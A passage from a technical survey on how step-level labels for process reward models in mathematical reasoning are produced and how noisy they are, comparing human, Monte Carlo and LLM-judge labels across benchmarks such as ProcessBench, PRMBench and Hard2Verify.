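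Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the solutions it lists as flawed, either because it names the wrong step or because the solution is sound. Suppose it is also wrong for 2% of the solutions it lists as correct. A verifier that always gives the true answer loses credit on exactly these solutions, so its score is

2 × 0.95 × 0.98 / (0.95 + 0.98) ≈ 96.5%.

| Wrong labels on "flawed" solutions | Wrong labels on "correct" solutions | Score of a perfect verifier |
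|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 92.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 86.9% |

Without an audit of ProcessBench, it isn't clear which row comes closest. The ceiling is probably lower for Olympiad-level problems, where the experts disagreed more.

Label errors matter less when verifiers are far from perfect. If two verifiers correctly locate 60% and 70% of first errors, and 5% of the labels are wrong, their measured scores will be about 57% and 66.5%. The gap shrinks slightly, but the better verifier still scores higher. When verifiers are nearly perfect, the ranking can change, because a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the annotators gets credit for them and can outscore one that is always right.

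Discarding disputed solutions raises the ceiling, because their labels are the most likely to be wrong, but it also makes the test easier. In the earlier illustration of ProcessBench's consensus rule, hard solutions fell from half of the original set to 29% of the finished one. A verifier that is right on 90% of the easy solutions and 50% of the hard ones would score 70% on the original set but 78% on the finished one. Anyone using it on new solutions, including disputed ones, should expect 70%.

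### Labels from sampled continuations

Wrong labels do more harm to a PRM when they follow a pattern. The usual training objective pushes the PRM's prediction for a step towards the share of similar steps labelled "correct". If careless slips put the wrong label on 10% of sound algebra steps, the PRM will learn to give such steps a probability of about 0.9 instead of nearly 1, and will still accept them at a threshold of 0.5. But if steps with a certain kind of error are consistently labelled "correct", the PRM will learn to accept that error, and more labels with the same flaw won't help. Automatic labels often have consistent errors of this kind.

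The most common automatic method is Monte Carlo estimation, which *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. Under the usual "hard" rule, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. The first error is the earliest step from which every continuation fails.

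With eight continuations per step, a 16-step solution needs 128 continuations. OmegaPRM, a 2024 method, reduces this number with a binary search. It tests a step near the middle, then searches the earlier or later half depending on the result. If the final answer is known to be wrong, four tests are enough to pick one of 16 steps, so the total falls to 32 continuations. The search assumes that once continuations fail from one step, they also fail from every later step, which may not hold for a solution that corrects itself.

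These labels show whether the completer can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the 20! solution from PRM800K, a good completer might notice after step 2 that 2⁵ × 10⁴ is not 200,000, correct the factorisation and finish with 40,000, so the false step would be labelled correct. On a hard problem, a sound step may be labelled incorrect because the completer fails to finish the solution from there.

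Sampling more continuations makes one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common. Suppose the completer has a 10% chance of succeeding from a sound step on a hard problem and a 10% chance of recovering from a particular error.

| Continuations per step | Sound step labelled wrong | Recoverable error labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

With eight continuations per step, a solution with four such sound steps before its first error has an 89% chance of having that error marked too early, if results are independent across steps.

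*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared sampled labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, which is consistent with the completer repairing the errors. On problems a completer could usually solve, most of its wrong labels were close to the true error, and they fell after it more often than before it.

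The labels also depend on which completer produces them. When Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions, the models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less often on longer solutions. Labelling long solutions also takes a lot of computing. Nearly a million steps took 23,040 hours on A100 processors, or about 83 seconds a step. PRM800K's guideline gave human annotators about 30 seconds a step, though on much shorter solutions.

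### Labels from a language model judge

Researchers can instead ask a language model to read the solution and judge each step. This doesn't require anyone to finish the problem, but the model may overlook an error or reject a sound step, as a person might.

First-error labels can be less reliable than accuracy on single steps suggests. If the first error is in the fifth step, the judge has to get five steps right to locate it. In the human audit by Yang and colleagues, the acceptance rates per step were 66.8% for GPT-4o, 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.3% for o1. If mistakes were independent, GPT-4o would locate the error 13% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20% and o1 83%. A judge's mistakes probably cluster in difficult solutions, so the real figures should be higher, but the gap between o1 and the other two would still be large.

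### Comparing the three kinds of label

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make the most useful comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on labels from each method, tested them on ProcessBench, and had each PRM choose the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets.

| Training labels | Samples | Omni-MATH errors located | Correct Omni-MATH solutions accepted | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
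|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, from Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled, new data | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge, new data | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, from PRM800K | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels. The PRM trained on sampled labels did better on GSM8K's easy problems (74.0 against 60.9), where a completer rarely fails from a correct step. On the Olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH, it rejected almost half of the correct solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's labels rejected fewer than 5%, but it still missed most of the errors.

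Human labels gave the best result with the least data, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems. This comparison isolates the effect of the labels less well, because the problems and solutions also differ. If anything, the solutions should have favoured the automatic labels, because Qwen models wrote the new training solutions and many of those in ProcessBench, while models fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the ones in PRM800K.

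The ranking in the last column is almost the opposite, and none of the four PRMs beat taking the most common answer (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues explain that when a PRM chooses among solutions, only the final answer is scored, so it isn't penalized for accepting a right answer with faulty reasoning. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) also found almost no correlation between how well PRMs judged steps and how often they picked a right answer. Better labels may therefore make little difference to someone who needs only the final answer.

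The advantage of human labels also disappeared on the long, self-correcting solutions that Yang and colleagues used. PRMs they trained on PRM800K's human labels and on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels both scored 0.758 at judging steps, compared with 0.828 for one trained on a reasoning model's judgements. The 0.828 may overstate their method's benefit, because o1 helped to produce the labels for this test as well. But the tie between the other two suggests that careful labels on short solutions don't prepare a PRM to judge very different solutions.

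### Training on noisy labels

Since 2025, several groups have tried to get more out of unreliable labels instead of paying for better ones. Zhang and colleagues took the simplest approach, keeping only the solutions for which sampling and the judge located the error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Like discarding disputed solutions from a benchmark, this filter probably removes many of the hardest cases.

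Based on where they found sampled labels go wrong, Ding and colleagues avoid problems that the completer seldom solves. Because the labels tend to mark the error slightly late, the researchers also give partial instead of full credit to steps just before the supposed error. A step's credit is the completer's success rate from that step divided by its usual success rate on the problem, up to a maximum of 1. If a completer solves a problem 80% of the time but succeeds from a particular step only 20% of the time, the step gets 0.25 instead of the full credit it would get under the hard rule.

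They report that ProcessBench F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when it is prompted to find errors without being trained as a PRM. If that was also the starting point here, the rise reflects both PRM training and cleaner labels.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate these effects. They first compared sampled labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K. The labels agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. PRM800K's annotators also had to reject true steps that were hard to check, so not every mismatch is a sampling error.

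They then improved the labels in two stages. First, a language model read the continuations that had reached the right answer. If a continuation succeeded only by correcting the step under test, it no longer counted as evidence that the step was correct. Second, they trained a PRM on the corrected labels. Wherever its prediction differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the prediction, and then they trained the PRM again.

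| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 30.4 |
| Sampled, without continuations that repaired the step | 44.3 |
| The same, then revised by the PRM | 57.4 |

The accuracies the researchers report imply about 47 for the middle row, not 44.3, but both stages clearly helped. The second stage is harder to justify in theory. The researchers argue that few labels are still wrong by then, so if the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is probably wrong. Yet even the corrected labels matched the human ones on only about 70% of steps. A PRM that revises its own training data could also reinforce its mistakes, and the gain on ProcessBench shows only that the good revisions outweighed the bad ones.

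Sun and colleagues go further and label steps using only the final answer. If it is right, they label every step correct, and if it is wrong, they label every step incorrect. In the 20! solution, this mislabels the first two steps. To limit the damage, the PRM divides its prediction for each step between "right", "wrong" and a third "buffer" option. Probability placed on the buffer can count towards whichever label the step has, so the PRM isn't forced to learn a label that looks doubtful. The buffer isn't available for the last step, where the final answer is the best guide.

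Their PRM scored 53.0, compared with 28.9 for one trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled step labels. This suggests that crude labels can be more useful than detailed ones if the training method allows for the errors in the crude ones. However, the score fell from 49.1 with 20% of the data to 41.7 with 40%, then rose to 53.0 with all of it. Given swings this large, its 3.5-point gap to the human-labelled PRM (56.5) means little.

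Human labels can also be combined with final answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses 20% of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions for which only the outcome is known. For each step, its PRM estimates the probability α that the step breaks a sound argument and the probability β that it repairs a broken one. If the argument was sound before the step with probability g, it is sound afterwards with probability

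g(1 − α) + (1 − g)β.

Applying this step by step links the human labels on early steps to the final outcome and allows for solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. The method improved search results by an average of 5.6% over the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released.

So the human-labelled PRM's score of 56.5 is no longer hard to reach without human step labels. The released PRM scored 73.5 after training on about 1.5 million samples, according to Xie and colleagues. But 56.5 is the result for one dataset from 2023, not an upper limit for PRMs trained on human labels. None of these studies collected new human labels on the same solutions for comparison.

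### People and models on the same tests

PRMBench is unusual in reporting a human score. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o insert specific kinds of error, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a redundant step, into correct solutions from PRM800K. Another model supplied alternative correct solutions. Five volunteers checked 10% of the 6,216 items and found that over 92% of the changes were correct and reasonable, so up to 8% may not have been.

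For the human score, three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications judged 450 items, 50 from each of nine categories, and each volunteer took three categories. The score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising sound steps and one for recognising wrong ones, and random guessing gets 50. It isn't comparable with ProcessBench's F1.

| Category | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
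|---|---|---|
| Redundant or circular steps | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| False or inconsistent steps | 84.3 | 71.8 |
| Missing conditions, subtle traps and alternative solutions | 86.0 | 75.3 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.8 |

People did much better than the best models of early 2025. The gap was largest for redundant and circular steps, which a verifier may accept because they are true. On alternative solutions with no errors, people scored 96.2 and Gemini 99.8, so people rejected sound steps more often. Each item had only one reader, so it is impossible to tell how much the score of 83.8 reflects these three volunteers.

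ProcessBench has no human score, but the agreement figures from Zheng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often one expert matched the final key. When the first three experts agreed, all of them matched it. When a fourth was needed, two of the first three matched it. When a fifth was needed, two of the first four matched it, a rate of 50%. Weighting these cases by how often they occurred gives the following estimates.

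| Source of problems | Flawed solutions matched | Correct solutions matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87% | 99% | 92 |
| MATH | 84% | 97% | 90 |
| OlympiadBench | 80% | 94% | 87 |
| Omni-MATH | 78% | 92% | 85 |

The experts' agreement with the key averages about 88. This overstates how well experts would do on ordinary solutions, because their own votes helped set the key, the most disputed solutions were removed, and they had reference solutions. Still, a verifier that scores in the high 80s matches the key about as often as one of the experts who made it. The 7B PRM scores 73.5 and its 72B version scores 78.3, both well below that level. Zheng and colleagues found that the reasoning model o1-mini did better than general models such as GPT-4o, so these PRMs are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

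Hard2Verify shows how much a verifier's score depends on the benchmark. The 72B PRM that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and some models fell from above 60 to below 20. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. The drop is partly due to harder problems and solutions written by stronger models, and partly due to a stricter labelling rule.

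GPT-5 had the highest location score in October 2025, with an F1 of 69.7. The ordinary average of its accuracies on the two kinds of solution was 70.6, which together with the F1 implies accuracies of about 63% and 78%. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B, with an F1 of 2.5 and an average of 49.4, gives about 1% and 98%. Pandit and colleagues don't give a score for people who had no part in making the answer key, so we can't tell from these results whether GPT-5 was better or worse than an annotator.

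These scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether current models match the annotators. The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues tested a pair of 2026 models. When the models and the physicists both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% between human annotators in the pilot. The pilot used fewer solutions and had no rule for abandoned approaches, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models were better.

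### When a strong verifier disagrees with the label

When verifiers were weak, researchers could reasonably assume that a disagreement with an expert label was the verifier's mistake. This assumption fails as verifiers improve. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, the verifier's mistakes are independent of the annotators', and when both are wrong about a solution, they give the same wrong answer.

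| Verifier's error rate | Disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 30% | 11% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 72% |

Once the verifier is as accurate as the answer key, a disagreement between them is no evidence of which is right, so someone has to check the mathematics.

In an example from Song and colleagues, a solution correctly reduces a product of cosines to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). The eighth step then proposes the formula for a *sum* of sines, which doesn't help here. The ninth states the formula correctly, and the next two apply it correctly. The twelfth wrongly simplifies the result to 2 × 1 × √2/2, which is about 1.41, when the sum is about 1.31. The key marks every step from the eighth onwards as wrong. Gemini accepted the ninth, eleventh and twelfth, among others, and lost credit each time.

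Arithmetic shows that Gemini was wrong about the twelfth step. The ninth and eleventh steps are true, so its verdicts on those are defensible. Whether the first error is the eighth step or the twelfth depends on whether an unhelpful suggestion counts as an error, which arithmetic can't settle. A labeler following the PRM800K instructions would reject the eighth step if the dead end was obvious and accept it otherwise.

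Disputes of this kind need a decision about the rule, which should then apply to every solution in the benchmark. For other disputes, an adjudicator can compare the two proposed answers without knowing which came from the key, as the physics study's lead author did. A counterexample or a short calculation will often settle the matter. If the verifier marks a step as false and the adjudicator can prove that it is, the label should change, no matter how many experts agreed on the original label.

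Choosing which labels to recheck can bias the result. If researchers review only solutions where one model disagreed with the key, their corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it. A fairer review would include disagreements with several models and a random sample of solutions where the models and the key agree. Only the random sample could reveal errors that both the annotators and the models missed.
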